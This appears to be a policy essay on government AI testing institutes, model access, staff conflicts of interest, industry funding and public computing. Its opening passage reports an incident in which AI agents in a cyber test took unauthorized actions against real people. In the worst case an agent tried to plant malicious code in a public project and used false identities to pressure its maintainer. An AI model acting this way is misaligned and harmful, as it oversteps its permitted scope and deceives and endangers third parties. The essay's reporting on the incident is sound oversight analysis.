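AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that went wrong in July. The institute ran a security challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access and with the developers' cyber misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, the AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

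The two OpenAI actions came from one run out of 35, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine runs out of 43. This large gap is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent of each other. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity. The figures show what Mythos 5 could do in these conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do it elsewhere.

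The institute also criticized itself for leaving internet access open without monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, and for not telling the agents to stay away from real people. It had set up some tasks incorrectly, so that they appeared to the agent to be impossible within the rules. It also stressed that the public could not buy the models in the form it had tested.

Those caveats are true and the report would have been worse without them, though a critic could read them as a favor to Anthropic and OpenAI. A better objection is that the institute could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because the agent had acted on a public website, where a stranger had already challenged its code. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents in July, so the report did less damage than it would have done a month earlier. Reports of a model's bad behavior can also advertise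 its abilities, and some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the new products, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. UK AISI's account contains no evidence of this. According to that account, the institute's own security staff discovered the problem from unusual network traffic.

The September finding is better evidence of independence. UK AISI reported on September 28 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Because the attacks were simulated, no outsider would have known about them if UK AISI had not published the result. The result would also be hard for OpenAI to use in advertising, because it showed a new product behaving worse than the old ones.

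UK AISI has published critical findings about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the charge that it will not publish bad news about the companies it depends on is wrong. It may still withhold some. The New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many critical findings remain unpublished. Smaller institutes may also be less willing to name companies, because a company could more easily do without them.

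### Has any company refused?

Companies were slow at first to give governments access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not given UK AISI their newest models before release, although they had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit five months earlier to let governments test them. UK AISI had announced in February that it had begun pre-release testing, so it seems to have had early access to some models but not others.

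Access improved later that year. The American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI followed in August, and in November and December the two institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. By then Google DeepMind had also worked with the British institute on testing its most advanced models, according to AISI. In July 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI receives the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports.

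There seems to be no confirmed public case since 2024 of any of those three companies refusing UK AISI access outright, which counts in favor of the voluntary system. But the word "core" could let a company exclude models that it considers minor or keeps for its own use. A delay would also be hard to detect, because the published terms contain no deadlines.

CAISI's testing covers other companies less fully. The announcements name five companies, and Meta is not among them, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded in May 2026 that every major American frontier laboratory now takes part. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined by public agreement 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the system is voluntary, companies can join late or stay out, and those that stay out longest may be the ones whose models most need testing.

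The clearest interruption came on June 12, 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic then cut off all its customers because it had no other easy way to comply. The University of Surrey says the controls ended on July 1, while the Oxford Martin School says they were only partially lifted.

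British civil servants are foreign nationals, so the quoted wording covered UK AISI's testers. It is not clear whether they lost access, but by July 25 they were running Mythos 5 in the test that went wrong. CAISI, UK AISI's closest partner, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. UK AISI's friendly relations with CAISI and Anthropic did not guarantee the British government access if the commerce secretary decided to restrict it.

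### Should governments be able to demand access?

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on July 7, within a week of the controls ending. The committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to technologies, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). It cited the order against Anthropic and later limits on OpenAI's newest models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. It also criticized the government's idea of sovereignty as a form of leverage, as Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports.

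UK AISI's expertise gives Britain some leverage over developers, who want weapons experts to test their safeguards. It gives Britain much less leverage over the US government, which has its own testers and classified information.

In a July 13 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appears. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes the report's argument that UK AISI has world-class technical skills but relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. UK AISI can therefore identify a risk without anyone being required to prevent it.

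The complaint about access is weaker than it was in 2024, at least for the three companies that Narayan named. It still applies to training information and to companies outside the voluntary arrangements, and a participating company could change its mind. The complaint about action is stronger than the one about access, because in every published case the developer decided what to fix and when to release. Those decisions often seem to have been good, but UK AISI had no power to overrule them.

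Ministers have defended the present system on practical grounds. Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere would "ensure resilient access" to their models and influence over how these developed (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) accepted that American companies provide most frontier models and said the aim was to use the best ones while protecting national interests. In July, Narayan pointed to the access UK AISI already had, though he did not rule out legislation.

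The events of June showed that "resilient" was too strong a word, but ministers could make a better argument from the tests. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for UK AISI and met its staff almost every week, and Anthropic gave testers live data from its filters. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to make the company's engineers suggest where to look. If compulsion led developers to supply only what the law demands, the institute could learn less, which is the danger in McCarty's model when a firm faces a less friendly agency.

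That is more a reason to design the power carefully than to do without it. Parliament could leave the weekly meetings alone and create a legal right of access for use only when cooperation fails. Developers would still want the free expertise, and they would know that refusing had consequences. The greater difficulty is that a company would almost certainly obey an American order forbidding access, even if British law threatened it with the loss of its British customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal therefore does not solve the committee's problem. The University of Surrey's suggestion that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other is more promising, though a future administration could break such a promise too.

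The EU already has the kind of power that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants for Britain. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and it can ask for source code. It must first consult a board of member states, and it can evaluate a model only if the developer's documents were not enough to judge compliance with the Act or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. A developer that withholds access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model.

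The Commission has been able to enforce this power only since August 2, 2026, and no evaluation under it appears to be public yet, so its record cannot be compared with UK AISI's. In April, Anthropic chose UK AISI, which had no legal powers, to test Mythos Preview, and did not choose any EU body. The Commission could not yet have required access. Even now it might have trouble doing so for a similar model, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, and Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public.

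Article 92 may matter even if the Commission rarely invokes it, since developers have more reason to answer an informal request when they know a formal demand could follow. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the Commission rarely uses the power because informal requests are working or because officials lack the staff or the will to use it. That will probably become clear only when a developer refuses a request.

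## Staff and money: who works in public institutions and who pays for them

A legal right to inspect a model is of little use to a government that employs nobody able to test it. Testers have to know how developers train models, where safeguards tend to fail, and how to bring out a model's full capabilities. People learn this mainly by working with large unreleased models, and AI companies own nearly all of those. Universities and non-profits also produce some good testers, but a government that wants a strong team quickly will probably hire from the companies it plans to test.

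### Hiring from the companies

The UK AI Security Institute has hired from AI companies since it began. It had announced recruits from OpenAI by October 2023 and from DeepMind by February 2024. In May 2024 it had just over 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, partly to hire more. It now has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ rather than from industry.

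Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. This lets the institute's findings reach the top of government quickly, and it means a former OpenAI manager helps advise on an industry in which OpenAI is one of the largest companies.

Below the senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". People who accept such a large pay cut are probably not there for the money, which gives some protection against industry capture. But these stints are temporary, and frontier AI companies are the obvious next employers for people with experience testing their models.

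Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the spring of 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. On those figures, a $100,000 stake would have grown to more than $22 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. An official with a holding like that could gain or lose a lot of money from a single report on a new model. Hogarth's sale removed this conflict and cost him a large potential gain, but selling shares does not change whom an investor knows or which of the industry's assumptions he shares.

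UK AISI does not appear to have published conflict-of-interest rules of its own. Its description of itself lists its leaders' former employers as a strength and does not mention shares, recusal or jobs after government. Its staff work for a government department, so they are covered by the general rules for British civil servants, which forbid officials to use their position for private gain and require some leavers to get approval before taking an outside job. Those rules do not settle whether a former OpenAI engineer may lead a test of an OpenAI model, or whether a tester who is discussing a job with Anthropic must stop working on Claude. The institute may well have sensible internal answers, and it could publish them without revealing anything about weapons or hacking.

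Strict rules would keep the former OpenAI engineer away from OpenAI's safeguards, even though she is the person most likely to know where they are weak, and that knowledge is much of the reason for hiring her. A reasonable compromise would let her help find flaws but leave the conclusions to colleagues who have never worked at the company.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but he was out of the job within days. He had reportedly given up Anthropic equity to take it. Keeping the equity would have been difficult because US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests.

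Accounts differ on why Burns lost the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the Commerce Department's version, in which it selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House pulled Burns from the job after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. The department's version gives no reason for the change, so it is compatible with the other two.

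Burns's former employer, Anthropic, had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply chain risk. Burns no longer had a financial stake in Anthropic, and if officials feared he would go easy on it, they could have kept him out of decisions about its models. They may have been more concerned about his association with a company that the administration was fighting. Removing officials for that reason does little to protect a testing center from industry, and it makes the center's staffing depend on which companies the White House likes at the time.

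CAISI also lost some expertise when Burns was removed. At OpenAI, he had led research on whether a weaker supervisor can control a more capable model, a problem close to the one a government tester faces. Fall, a neuroscientist by training, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration but had not come from a frontier developer. In June, after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Fall was reportedly behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. Burns would have been unusually well placed to judge what those executives told him, but he would also have been the official outsiders most suspected of favoring them.

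Fall resigned in July after three months. No public evidence connects his departure to a lack of industry experience, so his resignation does not show that Burns would have done better. The damage to recruitment is clearer, because a researcher considering leaving a developer for CAISI now knows that selling their shares may not be enough and that the job may last less than a week.

### What the hope of an industry job does to officials

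Economists have found evidence that officials who expect to move to industry make themselves attractive to employers in two ways. They may be lenient with the companies that might hire them, or they may show how good they are at finding faults, because companies pay well for people who know what an examiner will look for.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many examiners later join law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms.

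That gap alone does not prove favoritism, since an examiner who admires a firm's work might both treat its applications more leniently and later take a job there. So Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that an examiner might have hoped to join but never did. They used the location of an examiner's university to guess where she would like to live, and found that examiners were more lenient toward firms there too. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Other inventors also cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

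David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) reached a different conclusion about banking in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They used a large collection of public CVs to track American banking regulators in and out of government, and compared these moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, and even more people joined the agencies at those times. If regulators were trading leniency for bank jobs, one would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was light.

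Lucca, Seru and Trebbi think this fits what they call "regulatory schooling", in which regulators learn complicated rules in government and banks pay for that knowledge when the rules are causing them trouble. This gives regulators a reason to keep the rules complicated. The study compares whole states over time, so it cannot show how any one regulator treated the bank that later hired her.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) came closer to testing how rigorously individual officials work. It followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. The lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases harder than the others.

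The difference may come from what the future employer can see. A patent examiner decides alone, and a generous decision is worth money to a particular firm. A lawyer in court argues in front of firms that may hire her, and a weak case would show them little of her talent.

Testers at a public AI institute both test safeguards and write conclusions. When a tester breaks a safeguard and reports it privately, the developer sees how skilled she is and gets a better product, so the work serves both her career and the public interest. Writing the conclusions that ministers or the public will read is more like granting a patent, because a slightly softer sentence helps the company and few outsiders could tell that an earlier draft was harsher. An institute that worries about the revolving door should therefore pay more attention to who writes and approves its conclusions than to who runs its tests.

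AI also has far fewer employers than patent law, where an examiner who offends one law firm can apply to hundreds of others. A specialist in frontier models has perhaps half a dozen potential employers, and her institute may have tested models from most of them.

People have already moved from government AI work to developers. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US institute when it signed its first access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving government. Dean Ball advised the White House on emerging technology in 2025, spent time at a think tank and joined OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose comparison of public health agencies and the gun bureau appeared earlier, co-led California's working group on frontier AI. According to Anthropic, in January 2026 he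 became a trustee of the trust that helps govern the company, and he later stepped down to join the company itself.

Only Kelly worked at a testing institute, and none of the three moves shows that anyone favored a company while in office. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favoritism because examiners make very many similar decisions. The American institute had published only a couple of joint pre-release tests by the time Kelly left, so their method could not work there. UK AISI could make future research easier by publishing how many of its staff leave for developers and whether they had worked on those developers' models.

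### Budgets

UK AISI has a budget of £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. CAISI has $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, roughly 8,000 times UK AISI's budget and more than 70,000 times CAISI's.

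These ratios exaggerate the disadvantage. Most of the $725 billion pays for data centers and equipment, which also run online shops, video sites and other companies' software. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four companies, although they rent computing from some of them. An examiner also does not need to spend as much as the companies it examines, just as the American highway safety agency can crash-test a car without building a car factory.

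The British figure of £66 million also excludes public computing and what developers provide. UK AISI has priority access to computing that cost the government more than £1.5 billion, though it shares the machines with other researchers. Developers supply their models and their engineers' time under the access agreements.

Staff numbers are probably a better guide to what an institute can do. UK AISI's budget is about £660,000 for each of 100 technical staff, although it must also cover other staff and running costs. This suggests that civil service pay norms hold salaries down at least as much as a shortage of money does. CAISI is much worse off. If it spent its whole $10 million budget on people at UK AISI's top technical salary, it could hire about 50 of them and would have nothing left for travel, offices or computing. A center that small has to choose between testing less and accepting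 more help from other agencies and from developers.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund that takes money from the companies AISI tests. The fund pays for outside research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. It began with £15 million in July 2025 (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025) and totalled £27 million by February 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

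Four technology companies contribute to the alignment project. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, donates cloud computing credits. Anthropic also offered computing at the start, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The institute's announcement puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money, but gives no amount for the other three. Governments, charities and investors supply the rest.

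Researchers from 466 institutions sent the AI Security Institute more than 800 grant applications. The institute shortlisted 101, using criteria including relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team. The institute says each shortlisted applicant could then work with a "research sponsor" on its staff to improve the proposal. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants.

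OpenAI says that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more already vetted projects. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI could not easily have steered the choice if the institute had largely ranked the proposals before the money arrived. The money also pays for outside research rather than the salaries of the people who test OpenAI's models, so it creates a weaker tie than a testing fee would.

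Companies are somewhat more involved in the fund's direction than in its individual grants. The AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers who "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project, and two of them hold company positions. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, sits on OpenAI's board. The other, whose place the institute marks as to be confirmed, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. The remaining five include prominent academics and the head of an independent safety organization.

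The most direct overlap between an adviser and a grant involves a non-profit rather than a company. Yoshua Bengio is one of the advisers, and LawZero, which he founded, received one of the 60 grants. The institute does not say that the advisers choose grants, and LawZero's work is an obvious fit for the fund. But the institute does not explain in the announcement how it handles such overlaps, and an explanation would also be useful if a future grant went to someone close to OpenAI.

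Even if selection is fair, the fund supports research that developers want. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on making AI training more predictable. This work might help engineers steer models toward safer behavior, and the team will also test whether it speeds up training and improves performance. Another grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Their results could help regulators as well as developers. Companies have much less reason to pay for research on topics such as how often they break their own safety promises, and an alignment fund would not cover that subject. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this kind of agenda-setting, although here the companies joined a program that a public body had already designed.

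In February the AI Security Institute promised another round of applications for the summer. It puts the first round's awards at more than £27 million, about the whole of the fund, so another round would probably need new money. If the institute asks companies for that money, it will be asking while it tests their models. Even without any threat from OpenAI, for example, staff could notice that a harsh report might come while the institute was seeking the company's money.

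### Two older ways of using industry money

Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. They pay when they apply for approval of a drug, whether or not it is approved, and the fees now cover well over half the cost of reviewing medicines for people. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by a deadline, typically six or ten months. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the industry. The agency used the money to hire many more reviewers, and waiting times fell sharply. This benefited patients as well as companies, because slow reviews delay good drugs.

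*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Because few drugs are ever withdrawn, this estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the researchers' classification of some of the drugs. A longer analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

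Hurried reviewing is a likelier explanation than difficult drugs taking longer to review, because the problems cluster just before the deadline and not after it. If reviewers did hurry, the harm came from a condition attached to the money and did not require any company to bribe or flatter anyone. The fees themselves may have made reviews better by paying for more reviewers.

Developers that paid for a public institute could ask for a similar promise, perhaps a finished test within three weeks of receiving a model. This would sound reasonable, and in an industry that releases models every few months the institute might find it hard to refuse. It would be safer for a law to set the fee and leave the length of a test to the testers. (When a developer pays a private auditor, it can usually choose the auditor too, which adds a further problem.)

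The Health Effects Institute in Boston keeps its funders further away from its research. It began in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution, when car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust each other's science. The EPA and the vehicle industry have each supplied about half of its core funding. An independent board governs the institute, one scientific committee chooses the research, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes those results whether or not its sponsors like them.

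In the late 1990s, the EPA justified stricter limits on fine particles in the air by citing two large American studies that had linked them to earlier deaths. Industry groups and some members of Congress questioned the findings and demanded the data, which included confidential medical information. The Health Effects Institute arranged for an outside team under Daniel Krewski to get the data and check the work. The team's 2000 reanalysis largely confirmed the original results, even though those results supported rules that would cost the institute's industrial sponsors money.

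| Arrangement | What companies pay | Who controls the work | Where influence could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £5.6m from OpenAI, computing from AWS and Anthropic, an unstated amount from Microsoft | UK AISI, with outside reviewers | The choice of subject, and the wish for another round of funding |
| FDA drug review | Fees with each application | The FDA, on terms it negotiates with the industry | Deadlines and the five-year renewal |
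| Health Effects Institute | About half of core funding | An independent board and two separate scientific committees | Either sponsor's threat to stop paying |

The Health Effects Institute had an advantage that UK AISI lacks. Its two sponsors wanted opposite answers, so each had a reason to watch for favors to the other. In the Alignment Project, the British government and the companies mostly want the same thing, and none of them has an interest in catching UK AISI being too lenient with OpenAI. The Health Effects Institute also studies pollution in general and rarely has to evaluate one manufacturer's car. A jointly funded body that tested named AI models would probably come under more pressure, and the few companies paying for it would know whose product had failed.

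## National laboratories and public computing: whose hardware, on whose terms

Companies can also support public research with computing power instead of money. Suppose a university team wants to know whether a method of safety training still works on larger models. It has to train models of several sizes and repeat each run to rule out chance. Training the largest could take years on the department's few chips. The team can ask a cloud company for free credits or study a finished model through its developer's interface, or the student doing the work can leave for a company that has the chips. Each of these options makes the research depend on a company. The team could use only small models, but then it would not learn whether the method works on larger ones.

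Public computing gives the team another choice. How independent it makes the team depends on whether the government bought the machine or obtained time on someone else's.

### How large the gap is

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) compares purchases of Nvidia's H100, then the leading graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models. Princeton announced that it would buy 300 in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Harvard had bought 384 and the University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600, which put all three universities among the best equipped in the world. Academics who have any GPUs typically have one to eight.

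AI researchers tend to go where the chips are. In 2011, new AI PhDs were as likely to go into academia as into industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 percent chose industry. Pay accounts for some of this shift, and a public supercomputer doesn't change what researchers earn. The average American computer science professor earned $113,000, while a research scientist at a company like Meta earned $335,000.

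These figures are at least two years old, and public plans have grown since. In July 2026, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago asked companies to help it build a center with 100,000 GPUs. Argonne expects it to be the world's largest AI computing resource for science, engineering and medicine (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Elon Musk's company xAI was already training a model on 100,000 H100 GPUs in 2024.

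The problem is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and much useful research needs only a few GPUs. A team can look for flaws in a downloadable model without training its own. But some behavior appears only in large models, and researchers who cannot run them have to rely on what the developer reports or wait for a government institute to test the models.

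Klyman and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), argue that this shortage also skews policy debates. They think well-funded academics could be more neutral than company lobbyists about the costs and benefits of AI. That is probably right, though universities would receive much of the funding that Klyman and colleagues recommend.

### The National AI Research Resource

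The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* lists contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 partners outside government. The Energy Department offered time on its Summit supercomputer. Microsoft gave $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud service, and Nvidia gave $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered access to models. NSF also listed Amazon, Google, AMD and Palantir as partners, along with non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI.

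Researchers apply through a government portal, and successful applicants get an allocation on a particular machine or service instead of cash. The first projects were to cover safe and trustworthy AI, healthcare and the environment. NSF and its partner agencies select the projects, but donors can limit in advance who may use their gifts and for what research. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered access to Claude to ten researchers working on climate change.

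Research on safety and evaluations could easily embarrass OpenAI, so its restriction is not obviously self-serving. Anthropic's ten climate researchers are less likely to discover anything embarrassing about Claude. In both cases, researchers use the model through the company's interface, so they cannot inspect its weights and lose access if the company ends the arrangement.

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 projects, and NSF announced a permanent operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026), but is now becoming a lasting program. NSF still called it a pilot on its website in the autumn.

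Accounts of the center's budget differ by a factor of five. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reports that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post by a company that serves grant applicants, describes a single $35 million award spread over five years. NSF's announcement does not give an amount.

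Even the higher figure comes to only $175 million, whereas the federal task force that designed the NAIRR recommended $2.6 billion over six years. The new center will coordinate suppliers, run the portal and train users, while the computing will continue to come from other public machines and from companies. NSF pays separately for some large machines, including one at the Texas center. But if Microsoft and Nvidia stopped contributing, the operations center's budget could not replace what they gave to the pilot.

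### The objection that public computing would strengthen the cloud companies

Two research groups that study technology's effects on society objected to the NAIRR before it existed. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) told the task force that in the short and medium term the government could get computing on this scale only from the large technology companies. Public money meant to spread access to AI would therefore, they argued, go to the firms that already dominated it. Those firms would also supply the software and working environment, which shape what researchers find easy to do. The groups concluded that regulators and the public would find it harder to limit the companies' power.

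The two groups also pointed out that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which had asked for the resource, and that its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission recommended partnering with companies to avoid the start-up costs of a government-run data center. The two groups wanted the task force to drop shared computing altogether. They preferred funding for scholarships and for work on AI's harms by researchers in fields such as law, anthropology and history.

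John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford HAI, had already defended the use of commercial clouds. He told *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be a huge mistake because it would be obsolete within a few years, while cloud companies keep their equipment current. This is a serious argument about cost, but relying on commercial clouds would still create the dependence that worried critics. Other supporters saw a research cloud as a way to reduce corporate control. *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, an opinion article in The Hill, argued that it would broaden access to computing and data and encourage basic, non-commercial research.

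The pilot has partly supported each side. Microsoft and Nvidia donated their computing, so the pilot did not send them public money the way the critics had predicted. The gifts may still be good business, since students who learn on Azure may later choose it for their employers, and a credit costs Microsoft less than its list price. Sarah Myers West, a director of AI Now, was still skeptical after the pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

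The critics were too pessimistic about public institutions, which have continued to run their own large machines. If the task force had followed the critics' advice, technical researchers would have had fewer alternatives to company credits and jobs. But the critics were right that donated computing can come with restrictions on its use. Their claim that dependence would weaken regulation is the most important one for AI governance and the hardest to test.

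### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories usually have much larger computers than universities do, and much closer ties to the companies that build them. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which is meant to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. A shared platform will connect the laboratories' computers, data and scientific instruments. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), the laboratories are developing the platform's core with industry and other partners.

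In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. By July 2026 a consortium built around the mission had 41 members from industry, the non-profit sector and philanthropy, as well as the laboratories. The Department of Energy (2026) said members had committed more than $800 million in computing credits, AI models, cloud services, expertise and direct funding. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much of this is cash and how much is the companies' own products, valued at prices the companies set.

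Companies also take part in the research. Mark Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, counted 342 institutions in the mission's pool of projects, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted that applicants for $293 million in research money essentially had to include an industry partner, with a binding letter of commitment. He understood that the department had taken this money from existing research budgets. If he is right, some scientists now need a company's help to compete for money their field might once have received without it. Lockwood could not see what the companies would gain.

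### Who gets what from the Lux supercomputer

Lux, a supercomputer with just over 4,000 GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, opened to scientific users in November 2026. The terms of industry's involvement are unusually public. AMD supplied the processors, networking and software, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the servers. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that AMD also contributed part of the funding and that HPE made an in-kind investment of $37 million.

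The laboratory's computing facility, OLCF, operates Lux on behalf of the Energy Department, but public descriptions do not appear to name the legal owner. At the announcement in October 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that the laboratory would host the machines, the companies would pay for the hardware and software, and both sides would share the computing. The companies may therefore own some of the equipment, or may have handed it over in return for computing time. Bloomberg Government's *AMD's AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) reports a total of $1 billion in public and private investment in Lux and a second machine, Discovery, but the split does not seem to be public.

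Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where each node is a server with eight GPUs. Half goes to the Genesis Mission, for projects such as designing fusion plants and forecasting river flows. OLCF reserves the other half for paying customers, who can keep their work proprietary.

A paying customer must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, equivalent to running 40 nodes, or 320 GPUs, continuously. That is more than all the H100s Princeton bought. Five customers of that size would fill the paid half, so it will mostly serve large organizations.

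AMD will use some of the paid half to develop and test its own products, and offer some of its reserved time to new partners. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* goes further, citing the laboratory's statement that the half not reserved for Genesis will be available to AMD. It matters which description is more accurate, because a company that controls half of a national laboratory's machine, unlike an ordinary customer buying time on the same terms as everyone else, can decide which other companies use it.

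AMD also gains a prominent site where scientists will learn to use its chips and software, which helps it compete with Nvidia. The government gets the equivalent of about 2,000 modern GPUs without paying for all of them. That could well be a good bargain, but the public cannot judge it without knowing what AMD paid.

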